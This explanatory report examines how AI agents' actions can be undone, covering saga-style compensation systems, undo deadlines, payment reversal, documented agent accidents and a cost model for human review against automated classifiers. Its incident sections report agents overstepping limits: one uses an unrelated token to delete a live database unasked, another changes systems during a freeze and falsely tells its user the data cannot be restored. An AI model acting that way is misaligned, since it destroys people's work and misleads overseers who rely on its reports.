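### When the agent needs a reply

An agent that puts an email in an outbox still expects a response from its email tool. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) tells the agent that the email is in a queue, then sends it when the task commits. It also waits until earlier tasks that affect the same resource have finished, so that an agent doesn't confirm a booking that another agent is still changing. In a controlled test, Atomix released all 500 valid emails and none of the 500 invalid ones. This depends on correct labels, because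 Atomix holds back an action only if a programmer has marked it as irreversible.

Even a correctly labelled outbox can't make several external actions succeed or fail together. If a task ends with an email to a customer and a bank transfer, the email may go out before the bank rejects the transfer. Atomix then reports a partial commit to the operator.

A placeholder reply doesn't help an agent whose next step depends on the real one. If an agent asks a supplier for a price and will order only if it is below $500, it can't decide based on "your message is in the queue". *NaSh* (Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues, 2025) suggests a way to reduce the waiting. It describes a command line that accepts requests in ordinary language and asks the user before contacting outside services. When a program reaches a call to an outside service, NaSh would set aside that call and everything that depends on its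 result, carry on with the rest, and ask the user only when nothing else is left to do. In one data-analysis job, the user would see a single request covering all four outside calls. This reduces interruptions, but the job still has to wait for the user at some point.

Holding messages for a fixed time is simpler, but it only works if someone reads them during the hold, and short holds may catch few mistakes. Suppose staff notice half of an agent's bad emails within an hour of its writing them, half of the remainder in the next hour, and so on. A hold of *t* hours then catches a share of 1 − 2^(−*t*), which is 11% for ten minutes, 50% for one hour and 94% for four hours. The four-hour hold also delays every email by four hours, including those that were fine.

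Delaying payments also ties up money. If the refund agent from the earlier example issues 20 refunds an hour, each for $12, around the clock, and the shop holds each one for a day, the shop is holding $5,760 of customers' money at any time.

### Sagas and the cost of cancelling

An agent that books a trip can't leave the bookings in an outbox, because it needs to know whether the airline has a seat before it pays for a hotel. It also can't put them all in one database transaction, because the airline and the hotel keep separate records and are unlikely to lock them for an outside agent.

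*Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed dividing a long database job into a series of smaller transactions, so that other users can work in between instead of waiting for the whole job to finish. The system guarantees that either all the transactions succeed or it runs *compensating transactions* to amend the part that did. Each transaction has its own compensating transaction (*C*₁ for *T*₁, *C*₂ for *T*₂ and so on). If *T*₃ fails, the system runs *C*₂ and then *C*₁, because later transactions may depend on earlier ones.

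Suppose an agent books a $600 flight and a $400 hotel room, then finds that no rental cars are left. It cancels the hotel for a $40 fee and then the flight for a $75 fee. The traveller gets back $885 of her $1,000 and loses the other $115 to fees.

The agent can often reduce the expected fees by changing the order. Suppose the flight booking fails 2% of the time, the hotel 5% and the car 10%, independently of each other, and cancelling the car is free. If the agent books the flight, then the hotel, then the car, the average fee per attempted trip is

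0.98 × 0.05 × $75 + 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.10 × $115 = $14.38.

If the agent books the car first and the flight last, it pays a fee only when the flight fails after the other two bookings have succeeded. The average fee is 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.02 × $40, or 68 cents. The chance of completing all three bookings is the same either way. An agent should generally start with the steps most likely to fail and end with those that cost the most to cancel, as far as the job allows.

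Cancellation fees don't cover every effect of a cancelled booking. Outsiders see each step of a saga as soon as it commits, so they can act on a booking that the agent later cancels. For example, while the agent held a hotel's last room, the hotel may have turned away another guest, and cancelling doesn't bring her back. Agents that book several trips and keep only the best one would make this problem much worse.

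### When a cancellation fails

The hotel's website might return an error when the agent tries to cancel. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that handles cancellations outside the agent. RAC logs every tool call and pairs each tool with one that reverses it, such as "book flight" with "cancel flight". It takes details such as the confirmation number from the log. When a call fails, RAC retries it if the fault seems temporary, then asks a language model for an alternative. If that doesn't work, RAC compensates for all the completed steps, starting with the latest.

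If one of these cancellations fails, RAC logs the error and reports it to the user. According to its pseudocode, it then stops without attempting the remaining cancellations. In the example, RAC cancels the hotel first, so if that failed, the flight would stay booked too, and the traveller would have $1,000 of bookings to sort out herself. If RAC went on to cancel the flight, she would lose at most $475, even if the hotel refunded nothing. Continuing isn't always safe, because one cancellation may depend on another, as when a shop requires its goods back before it refunds the money. It would make sense to skip only the steps that depend on the failed one.

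The agent could also try the hotel again later. But retrying a refund may pay it out twice, so compensating steps need idempotency keys as much as the original steps do.

*Agent libOS* treats any compensation as a separate operation that needs its own authorisation. This is sensible, since an agent that cancels the wrong booking causes new harm. The agent's main credential may expire before it has to cancel anything, so a company could issue a second one that lasts longer and can only cancel the bookings from that job.

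If RAC can't find a compensating tool for an action, it treats the action as having no side effects, which seems dangerous. Perera and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification. It is harmless for tools that only read data, but a tool that sends emails or wires money abroad may have no compensating tool precisely because nobody can reverse the action. Waghmare and Sufi's rule, which treats every unclassified tool as irreversible, is much safer.

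Mohammadi and colleagues tested how well such systems recover from failed calls. They ran 30 simulated customer-service tasks with GPT-4.1 and gave each tool call a 30% chance of a fault. Some faults occurred after an action had taken effect but before the agent got a reply, and others occurred during a cancellation. Atomix finished 57% of the tasks without leaving duplicates or failed cancellations. Most of the alternatives, including ordinary saga compensation, finished 0% to 7%. However, a simpler method that returns to a saved checkpoint and replays the work finished 53%, only one task fewer than Atomix. Atomix's advantage over that method is in handling actions that replay can't undo, such as sending emails.

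The 30% fault rate is a stress test, and the researchers wrote their own versions of the alternatives. The experiment also leaves out silent failures, such as booking the wrong week, which wouldn't trigger compensation.

### SagaLLM

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) adapts sagas to groups of language-model agents. Its design example is a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne on a budget of $5,000, with two flights, two hotels and a train. A model drafts the itinerary, the traveller approves it, and the system makes the five bookings in order. If one fails, the system cancels earlier bookings as needed, and the model replans the affected part of the trip. Separate agents check the work, such as whether the hotels cover every night. Each sees only a small part of the job, because models tend to lose track of facts in a long conversation.

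The SagaLLM experiments used scheduling puzzles and involved no bookings. In one, several friends have to get to a wedding by 3 p.m. with two cars and two errands on the way. At 1 p.m. an accident triples all travel times to and from the airport, and the models have to revise the plan. DeepSeek R1's new plan had a driver leave for the airport at 1:05, although he had already arrived there at 12:40 under the original schedule. SagaLLM avoids this kind of mistake by recording completed actions outside the model and treating them as fixed.

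Chang and Geng say that only SagaLLM handled the accident correctly, but they also describe the plan by OpenAI's o1 as feasible. In any case, compensating for a step in a schedule means crossing it out, which costs nothing and can't fail. The experiments are therefore evidence for keeping a reliable record of what has happened, but very little evidence of how well SagaLLM would cancel a real hotel booking.

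Perera and colleagues criticise SagaLLM for relying on a language model to find the right compensating action and its inputs. A model that makes up a confirmation number could leave the booking in place or cancel someone else's. They also found that unexpected faults could cause SagaLLM to go through rounds of replanning that use a lot of computation. They report that on complex problems, RAC was 1.5 to 8 times better than recovery methods based on language models, in both time and the amount of text processed. RAC has the same risk when nobody has specified a compensating tool, because it then relies on a model to find one.

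Both systems respond to a failure during the job. To compensate for an error discovered a month later, a company would also need the kind of record Ding and colleagues call for, which links each action to the information it was based on.

### Undo deadlines

Many actions are reversible for a limited time, but an agent often has no standard way to find out how long. Gyawali and colleagues propose that online services offer an "undo" version of each call and return an *undo context* with every reply, containing instructions for reversing the call and the deadline for doing so. If a travel site books a flight that can be cancelled within 24 hours and a hotel room that can be cancelled within six, it would give the agent the earlier deadline of six hours.

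Likewise, an agent can fully reverse a whole job only until the earliest deadline for undoing any of its actions. Suppose it books a flight at 9:00 on Monday that can be cancelled within 24 hours, and finishes booking the rest of the trip at 15:00 on Tuesday. By then it is too late to cancel the flight, so a person would have to check the job before it is finished to be able to reverse all of it. An agent that tracked the deadline could ask for a check on Monday evening, or book the flight last.

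A single deadline doesn't show which actions can still be undone after it passes. In the travel example, the agent could still cancel the flight after the six hours were up, but not the hotel. Cancellation fees may also rise in stages. A list of deadlines and cancellation fees for each booking would be more useful, although each service would have to provide more information.

Gyawali and colleagues haven't built this part of NaSh, and it depends much more on the services than on the agent, because each service's programmers would have to write the undo routines. The researchers expect that some services would reverse an action but keep the payment, and that others wouldn't support undo at all. A hotel that profits from late cancellations, for example, has little reason to make them easier.

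### Payment disputes, escrow and insurance

Institutions can reverse some actions that software can't. Banks can void fraudulent payments, and US federal law lets consumers dispute fraudulent credit card charges. Chan and colleagues' *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes *rollback infrastructure*, which would combine ways to undo an agent's actions with a standard way to request a reversal. For example, the administrators of a messaging service could delete a malicious message that spreads from one agent to another. Two users could also agree that a deal between their agents is void if an independent monitor finds that one agent manipulated the other.

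Rules against fraud don't fit an agent's honest mistakes well. If a user gives an agent her card details and it orders 50 chairs instead of 5, it isn't clear that anyone has defrauded her. She may have to rely on the shop's returns policy, unless lawmakers or card companies write rules for such cases.

Another approach is to delay payment. With *delayed settlement*, the parties agree on a deal now but the payment goes through later, which leaves time to correct an error. With *escrow*, a third party holds the payment until the seller has met agreed conditions. Chan and colleagues discuss escrow as a way for agents to make believable promises, but it also means that the money may still be returnable if an error is found. However, neither side can use the money in the meantime. The third party also checks only the conditions in the agreement, so if an agent orders 50 chairs by mistake and the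 seller delivers them all, the payment still goes through.

Reversing a payment often moves a loss to someone else. If a customer gets $200 back for goods that a shop has already posted, the shop may lose the goods. Chan and colleagues point out that merchants find it harder to predict demand when the share of orders that customers undo varies a lot. A shop with 1,000 orders would need stock for 990 of them if customers undid 1%, but only 800 if they undid 20%. Handling the requests also takes staff or computing time. Merchants may therefore resist allowing reversals, and Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could step in where the benefits outweigh these costs.

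Easy reversal might also make people careless. If somebody else covers the losses from an agent's mistakes, its developer has less reason to prevent them and its user has less reason to watch it. Economists call this *moral hazard*. Chan and colleagues suggest offering rollbacks on the terms of an insurance policy, with premiums, deductibles or co-payments. With a $100 deductible and a 20% co-payment on the rest, a user whose agent wasted $1,000 would pay $280 herself. That gives her a reason to watch the agent, but it gives the developer no reason to prevent mistakes unless the insurer also charges more for agents that make more of them.

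## What was lost and recovered in real accidents

An insurer covering agents' mistakes would want to know how much of a typical loss victims recover. Most public evidence comes from a handful of accidents, and the best-known one ended quite differently from what the first reports described.

### PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. A coding agent deleted the company's live database on 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Its founder, Jer Crane, gave the fullest account the next day in an X post, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

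The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in the company's *staging environment*, a test copy of its systems, when it ran into a credential that didn't match. It looked for another and found a token, which works like a password, in a file unrelated to the job. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's data, but it could also delete storage volumes, roughly the cloud's version of hard disks. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, but it sent Railway a single request to delete a volume that held the live database, which by Crane's account took nine seconds.

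Crane and Railway disagree about why the token was so powerful. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full power over an account and that nothing had warned him. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab replied in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company did offer narrower tokens. He conceded that Railway hadn't made the choice obvious and that the easiest route produced a token with more access than the work required.

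When a customer deleted a volume through Railway's website, the company waited 48 hours before erasing it, and the customer could cancel in the meantime. The agent's request instead went through an older programming interface, where deletions took effect immediately and were apparently irreversible.

Crane noticed the loss quickly and says he alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. But the database's backups seemed to be gone too, because Railway kept them in the same volume. Railway warns in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes all of its backups. The newest copy Crane could find was three months old. He restored it and spent Saturday helping rental companies rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails, while drivers were arriving to pick up cars.

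Crane published his post more than 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. In early news coverage, The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’* said that significant gaps remained, and Techzine said that PocketOS could not fully recover the past few months of data.

The data came back that Sunday. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, quotes Crane as saying that Railway's chief executive "got our data restored within 30 minutes" of finding out. The chief executive, Jake Cooper, confirmed this, counting the 30 minutes from when he and Crane made contact. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces another post in which Crane announced the recovery. Abdelwahab wrote that the customer was "back up with all their data". Crane and Railway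 agree that Railway recovered the data, but the claim that nothing was missing is Railway's.

Railway keeps disaster backups at another site in case it loses a data centre. Abdelwahab also explained that the deletion had made the volume's ordinary backups look unavailable on the website. He didn't say outright which copy the company used.

The main permanent loss for PocketOS and its customers was time. The rental companies worked with missing or improvised records for about two days, including a Saturday morning at the counter, and no backup could restore that time. Someone presumably also had to merge the recovered database with whatever customers had entered since Friday, although neither company describes this. The earlier formula for lasting harm counts the delay before anyone discovers an error, but at PocketOS most of the harm built up after the discovery, while people waited for the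 data.

### A recovery that other customers can't count on

Railway now waits 48 hours before deleting any volume, however the request is made, and it also delays deleting backups. This would give a company in PocketOS's position two days to cancel. The delay doesn't help if an agent deletes the data inside a volume rather than the volume itself.

A Railway customer, docrocket-mad, reported in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* that a command inside the database had destroyed a business's bookings, customer details and financial records. The customer cited the PocketOS recovery and asked for the same recovery. A reply on Railway's forum explained that the cases differed. Deleting a volume is an event on Railway's own systems, for which it keeps safeguards, but a command inside the database looks to Railway like ordinary use. Railway couldn't reverse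 the command without backups that the customer had set up. The customer had saved a copy of the damaged files and was trying to reconstruct the records from the database's log.

In *Database Recovery*, Railway's automated assistant was blunter with persone950, who had deleted a live database by mistake. It wrote that the company doesn't recover data lost through a user's own actions. Neither customer mentioned an AI agent, but an agent with access to a database could run the same commands. If Cursor had emptied the tables at PocketOS instead of deleting the volume, Crane might have been left with only his three-month-old copy.

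### What an agent writes afterwards

Much of the coverage of PocketOS focused on the agent's "confession". When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent wrote that it had guessed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and that it had violated every principle it was given.

This text is poor evidence of why the agent acted. A language model asked to explain itself produces an answer that fits the conversation so far. The conversation usually includes the agent's actions and the rules it was given, so the model can often list those actions correctly, but it doesn't include the computation that led the model to choose them. The explanation about staging may be true, but the model could have written it just as easily if it were false. A system trained to please users is also likely to apologize when an angry user asks what went wrong.

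In its confession, the agent even seems to overstate its offence. The one rule it quotes from its instructions forbids destructive *Git* commands unless the user requests them, which doesn't literally cover deleting a storage volume. The most important details, such as the token and the single request, are better supported because Railway confirmed them.

An earlier accident shows how misleading such statements can be. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for software entrepreneurs, was testing a coding agent made by Replit. According to Fortune (2025), the agent changed live systems and wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and more than 1,190 companies. Lemkin said this happened during a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any changes. The claims that the agent had panicked and had destroyed months of work in seconds come from text it generated when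 Lemkin questioned it.

The agent also falsely told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data. Replit spokesperson Patrick Purvis said in IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* that the company had reversed the deletion using *checkpoints*, its saved versions of a project. He said the agent had "hallucinated" that recovery was impossible, and that Replit now makes it search the documentation before answering such questions.

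A false statement of this kind can make a recoverable loss permanent. A user who believes it may rebuild from scratch, or save new work over the space that still holds the old files. Anyone who loses data should therefore ask the hosting company, or read its instructions, before relying on the agent's answer. Replit's documentation now explains how to restore a development database along with the code by returning to a checkpoint.

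### 48,000 files in 103 seconds

TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reported in September 2026 that Claude Code had allegedly deleted 48,218 of a developer's files in 103 seconds. The claim comes entirely from the developer's Reddit post, which is no longer online.

TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a developer who asked an agent to repair software for analysing stock-options data. The developer told it to copy the relevant files, work on the copies and leave the originals alone. Ten of the 11 repair jobs went smoothly. The last involved replacing an old test copy of the project. That copy contained 614 *junctions*, which look like ordinary Windows folders but lead to folders elsewhere on the computer, in this case the live folders. When the agent deleted the old test copy, the deletion followed the junctions and emptied the live folders too. It removed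 about 55,550 files, of which only around 7,300 should have been deleted.

Git should have made this easy to reverse, but the deletion also destroyed the store where Git kept the contents of every earlier version. Git could still list thousands of filenames but could not recover the files. People replying to the post criticised the developer for having no copy on a remote service such as GitHub. Some suggested file-recovery software or Windows' own saved copies, but it is unclear from the coverage whether either worked or how much of the loss was permanent.

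The agent reported the damage itself, in a message telling the developer to stop and read. This probably helped the developer discover the damage sooner, but it couldn't restore anything. In two other cases, also known mainly from the user's own account, recovery depended on an ordinary copy.

- William Baude, a law professor, asked Claude to update page numbers in his lecture notes and went to lunch. He returned to a message admitting that it had deleted his syllabus and a year of notes. He got them back through Dropbox, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*.
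- Sebastien Guillemot, a developer, had Claude write a clean-up script with a check to stop it from deleting his home folder. The check correctly identified the folder as dangerous. The test then cleaned up after itself using the same variable, which still pointed to that folder, and deleted it. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that he interrupted the process too late, but recovered most of the data from Git, session logs and other records.

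### The television edit

In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of a season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige*. Its anonymous sources claimed that Mastiff, the production company, had given the agent access to its server. The broadcaster, TV4, postponed the premiere from 22 November to 2027. The raw footage survived, but *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the backup system failed, so the editors have to start again.

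TV4 disputes that AI was responsible, and its statements grew firmer over time. According to The Insider's Russian-language report *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*, TV4 first spoke of a technical fault and said it knew nothing about an AI agent. Its programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then said that no AI agent had acted independently, which left open the possibility that an employee had been using an AI tool. Later TV4 announced that its investigation had found "the human factor" at Mastiff, not AI, to blame. Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* nevertheless said Lindqvist had not entirely ruled out AI. On 19 October, Priestley (2026) reported TV4's denial in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*.

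TV4 hasn't published the details of its investigation, and both it and Mastiff have reputations to protect. But the claims that an agent was to blame are all anonymous, so this isn't a confirmed agent accident. Nobody disputes that the backup failed, and that failure would have done as much damage if an employee had deleted the files by hand.

### Knight Capital

Long before language models, software could do damage faster than people could stop it. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost more than $460 million after about 45 minutes of faulty trading. The US Securities and Exchange Commission reconstructed the events in an October 2013 order.

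Knight was installing new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to stock exchanges, and a technician missed one. That server still contained an old, unused function. The new code reused the signal that had once switched this function on, so when the market opened, the server began sending orders without registering that earlier ones had gone through. While handling 212 customer orders, it made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owing about $3.15 billion of others.

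Before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned the fault, but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. In their first attempt at a repair, staff made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which caused those to malfunction too.

Knight could restore its software, but the trades were external effects, and each had another party who expected to keep it. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks, and Knight had to sell the rest of its unwanted positions at a loss. The software followed fixed rules and used no AI, so the case isn't evidence of how often agents make mistakes.

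### Why accidents don't give a failure rate

A failure rate is the number of accidents divided by the number of jobs. News reports cover only some of the accidents and don't give the number of jobs. Twenty deletions would be alarming if agents had done 10,000 jobs, but reassuring if they had done 100 million.

Reports also come disproportionately from the worst cases. Suppose agents accidentally delete 1,000 projects, and the owners recover 950 of them. If 2% of the owners who recover their work and 40% of those who lose it post about the accident, the public sees 19 recoveries and 20 permanent losses. About half of the reported deletions are permanent, although the true share is 5%. These numbers are invented, but the same bias would occur whenever people are more likely to post about a permanent loss than a recovery. Other accidents go unreported because companies have good reason to keep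 quiet about their own mistakes, or because nobody has noticed that records were corrupted.

Published accounts of accidents often lack later corrections. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects AI incidents from the news. Its entry *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists "significant data loss" and doesn't mention the recovery. The entry, whose summary was written by an AI system, also gives the outage as 30 hours, which is roughly how much time had passed when Crane wrote his post, a day before the data returned. Tom's Hardware's article about Baude lists the television edit among earlier agent accidents, with the word "reportedly" but without TV4's denial. Someone counting accidents from these accounts would record a permanent loss at PocketOS and an agent's mistake at Mastiff.

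Zhong and colleagues' collection of 290 public reports is more systematic than a search of the headlines, but it also lacks a count of how often agents were used. Without that count, it is hard to compare products too. Crane's post lists several earlier complaints about Cursor, but a widely used agent would attract more complaints than an obscure one even if it were safer.

A company that runs agents could calculate its own accident rate by logging every job and checking a random sample, including jobs that seemed to go well. It would also need to record accidents it fully reversed, which are the least likely to reach the news.

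### The safeguards that were missing

The accidents are more useful for finding gaps in protection, provided that the facts are reasonably secure.

| Accident | Time taken | What came back | Safeguard missing or failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | One request, reportedly nine seconds | The database, about two days later | A token limited to domain names, and a delay before deletion |
| Replit | "Seconds", in the agent's own words | The database, from checkpoints | A freeze that the agent couldn't override |
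| 48,000 files (one person's account) | 103 seconds | Unknown | A test copy separate from the live files, and a remote backup |
| Television edit (AI's role disputed) | Unknown | Raw footage only | A working backup |
| Knight Capital (no AI agent) | About 45 minutes | Trades in six stocks | An automatic limit on the firm's total position |

PocketOS would have avoided the loss if the token had had narrower permissions, or if the staging agent had been unable to reach live credentials. Crane says that the project's instructions told the agent not to take destructive steps without permission, but nothing enforced them. The freeze at Replit evidently wasn't enforced either, since the command went through.

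In the case of the 48,000 files, the agent apparently tried to follow its instruction to leave the originals alone, but neither the instruction nor the test folder's name controlled which files a deletion would reach. An operating-system limit that checked each file's real location and allowed changes only inside the test copy would probably have stopped the deletion at the first junction. Git's history was stored on the same disk, so the deletion put the whole project at risk.

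Knight had the most time to react but recovered the least. Its staff watched the faulty account by eye, and no automatic control compared the account's growing position with what the firm could afford. The unwanted positions totaled about $6.65 billion, or roughly $148 million a minute if they grew steadily. At that rate, an automatic limit of $100 million would have stopped the trading in about 40 seconds. If the loss had shrunk in proportion, Knight would have lost around $7 million instead of $460 million.

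## Whether recovery can replace a check before the act

Someone who read the agent's request at PocketOS before it ran might have stopped the deletion. Railway recovered the data anyway, so a company with good backups could reasonably ask whether anyone needs to read such requests. In *GoEx*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argued that often nobody does. Code is hard to understand, so a reviewer may learn little from a proposed command about what will happen, while the result is usually easier to judge. If she can undo a bad result, or knows in advance that the damage will be limited, she can let the agent act and check the result afterwards.

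Patil and colleagues compare judging an agent's result after it acts to tasting a cake instead of checking the recipe. They concede that for an audit report it may be better to check the process. Many jobs for agents fall between the two. If an agent moves 40,000 customer records, anyone can see whether the new table has 40,000 rows, but 40 wrong addresses among them would look just like correct ones.

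### How GoEx undoes an action

GoEx is a program that carries out a language model's actions. When the model sends a Slack message, for example, GoEx can look in a table for the call that reverses it. If the table has no entry, GoEx prompts the model to write the reversing call, then records whether it worked. Patil and colleagues say that this gives "no guarantees", but that it lets the model be wrong at most once. Even one error is unacceptable when an action destroys the only copy of something. Developers who need more certainty can fill in the table themselves and restrict the agent to those calls.

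For databases and files, GoEx can first test a reversal in a container. But the model both writes the reversal and helps create the test, so one misunderstanding could make both wrong. Relying on database transactions or Git instead is more dependable but can make other users wait.

For actions that can't be reliably reversed, such as sending an email, GoEx limits the damage by withholding credentials. If a user mentions Slack in her request, the agent gets her Slack key but not her bank key. She might tolerate a pizza delivered to the wrong address, but not a mistaken bank transfer.

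The 2024 paper describes a design but reports no experiment. Other researchers have since tested parts of the idea. STRATUS repaired far more faults when it undid failed attempts before trying again, and with YoloFS, Claude reversed the hidden damage in most of its test tasks. However, YoloFS and Cordon both hold changes back until they are checked. The reviewer sees an actual result, as Patil and colleagues wanted, but before the commit, so these systems improve the check before the act rather than replace it.

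There is much less evidence about recovery after the commit. Ding and colleagues found that none of the benchmark families they reviewed reports how often a system recovers from corrupted data or how many resources the recovery uses.

### Reviewers who stop reading

The other argument against prior approval is that people do it badly. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term *approval fatigue* for when users get so many requests that they stop paying close attention.

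To measure how well people review commands, Anthropic had a research vendor run a coding study with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. They caught about 17% of these commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length.

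The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured. They weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. A programmer protecting her own files might do better. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, since it was about to make the classifier the default. Still, the company's usage data are consistent with it. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, although most of those are presumably harmless. They reject 39% of the whole plans that Claude presents for approval. A plan gives them more to disagree with, but people may also think harder about one large decision than about the fiftieth small one.

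Some approval prompts don't give even an attentive reader enough information to judge the command. In 31 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, the user approved a request that didn't reveal what the command would do. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises everything inside the script. In 80 reports, including some of those 31, the user had turned on automatic approval.

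### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose an action goes wrong with probability *p*. Let *L* be the loss if nobody recovers anything, *u* the unrecoverable share and *K* the cost of the recovery work. Without a review, errors cost an average of

*p* × (*uL* + *K*)

per action. A reviewer who catches a share *q* of the bad actions reduces this to (1 − *q*) × *p* × (*uL* + *K*), but each review costs *c*. Review therefore pays if

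*c* < *q* × *p* × (*uL* + *K*).

Suppose an action has a 0.5% chance of causing a $10,000 error, and a reviewer catches 80% of errors. If none of the loss is recoverable (*u* = 1) and nobody spends money trying to recover it (*K* = 0), a review is worth up to 0.8 × 0.005 × $10,000 = $40. If recovery costs $50 and leaves only 1% of the loss, a review is worth up to 0.8 × 0.005 × ($100 + $50) = $0.60. With a reviewer who costs $60 an hour, a review is therefore worth doing only if it takes at most 40 minutes in the first case and 36 seconds in the second.

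Real reviewers may catch far fewer errors. The table uses the catch rates from Anthropic's test with the same *p* and *L*:

| Reviewer | Share caught | Worth when nothing is recoverable | Worth when *u* = 1% and *K* = $50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewer (assumed) | 80% | $40.00 | $0.60 |
| Average tester | 13.6% | $6.80 | $0.10 |
| Tester after 50 or more prompts | 5% | $2.50 | $0.04 |
| Classifier | 89% | $44.50 | $0.67 |

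At $60 an hour, a ten-second review costs about 17 cents. That is more than an average tester's review is worth for a recoverable action, but far less than even a tired tester's review is worth for an irreversible one. So approval fatigue is a good reason to stop reviewing recoverable actions, but not irreversible ones. If seeing fewer prompts keeps reviewers as alert as the testers were early on, each review of an irreversible action is worth $8.50 instead of $2.50.

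Adding a person to a classifier helps less than their separate catch rates suggest, because the two catch many of the same errors. The classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers caught only 6 of those. By the formula, adding a person's check to the classifier's is worth about 28 cents per irreversible action, barely more than the glance costs. That figure comes from commands that were plainly dangerous. A person might add more when recognizing the error depends on something only she knows, such as which of two suppliers the company has stopped using.

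The formula also leaves out the cost of blocking good actions. If the reviewer wrongly rejects 1% of them and each rejection costs $20 in delay, this adds about 20 cents to the average cost of a review. That hardly matters when a review is worth $40, but it takes away a third of the value when a review is worth 60 cents.

### Not knowing whether the undo will work

An operator who sets *u* at 1% is trusting backups that may never have faced a real loss. Suppose she thinks there is a 95% chance that they work and leave *u* at 1%, and a 5% chance that they fail completely. Her average *u* is then

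0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 1 = 5.95%,

and the careful reviewer's check is worth $2.58 instead of $0.60. Most of its value now comes from the unlikely case in which the backups fail.

If each review costs $1, it is worth buying when *u* is above 2%, because at 2% *uL* + *K* is $250 and 0.8 × 0.005 × $250 is $1. She should skip the reviews if *u* is 1%, but her actual doubts put *u* above 2%, so she should pay for them.

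She could also test the backups. If a practice restore showed for certain that they worked, she could stop reviewing, which would lower her average cost per action from $1.15 to $0.75. There is a 95% chance of that result, so the test is worth about $380 for every 1,000 actions, not counting the benefit of finding and repairing a broken backup. One successful restore wouldn't be enough evidence, though, because skipping the reviews is right only if complete failures are rarer than about 1 in 100. By the earlier 3/*n* rule, she would need around 300 clean practice restores to be 95% confident of that.

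Public reports give some reason for pessimism about *u*. Where Zhong and colleagues could tell how a case ended, the user permanently lost everything affected in 23% of reports and part of it in another 17%. Recovery took substantial effort in 29% and was easy in 31%. These percentages are shares of reports rather than of harm, and the set of reports is skewed, so they can't give a value for *u*. But a company that estimates *u* at 1% should have a better reason than that it keeps a backup.

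Averages also understate the value of review when one loss could ruin the operator. A small firm that would close after losing its customer database should pay more to protect it than the formula suggests.

### Errors that surface late and harm that can't wait

The formula treats *u* as fixed, but recovery usually gets harder while an error goes unnoticed. Patil and colleagues themselves warn that feedback on a language model's actions can arrive late, after other work has been built on them. In the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell when the user noticed the harm, the user noticed immediately in 83%, later in 10% and never in 8%. The harm that users never noticed was mostly silent theft of passwords and keys, which security researchers reported.

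A backup is useless against an error that nobody notices. Suppose 8% of errors stay hidden and the other 92% have a *u* of 1% and a recovery cost of $50. The average *u* is then 8.9%, and the careful reviewer's check is worth about $3.75, six times as much as before. The check is probably worth less than that, since an error that leaves no trace afterwards may also be hard to spot beforehand. Still, an advance check happens on schedule, while recovery can't start until someone suspects a problem.

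People can also suffer harm before the records are perfectly restored. Suppose an agent at a pharmacy wrongly cancels a repeat prescription on Friday, and the staff restore the record on Monday. If we count only damage to the database, *u* is zero, and with a *K* of $50 a review is worth 20 cents. But the patient has gone three days without medicine. If such errors cause patients an average of $2,000 in harm, the review is worth $8.20.

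The calculation is easy once it includes the harm to the patient, but the pharmacy, which makes the calculation, does not bear that harm. Putting a price on the harm also assumes that money could make up for it, which few people would accept if the patient ended up in hospital. A pharmacy could sensibly require a check on every cancellation without estimating *p*.

### Shared faults and bolder operators

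When thousands of agents make the same small mistake, reviewing a few of their actions can be worth the money even if reviewing every action is not. Suppose each error costs 50 cents and a careful reviewer catches 80% of the errors she looks at. At an error rate of 0.5%, reviewing one action is worth a fifth of a cent. But suppose a faulty update makes all the agents get 5% of their actions wrong. If she examines 60 random actions before the agents' work takes effect, she has a 91% chance of finding at least one error, which could be enough to stop the whole batch. The per-action calculation leaves out this benefit because it counts only the error prevented in the action under review.

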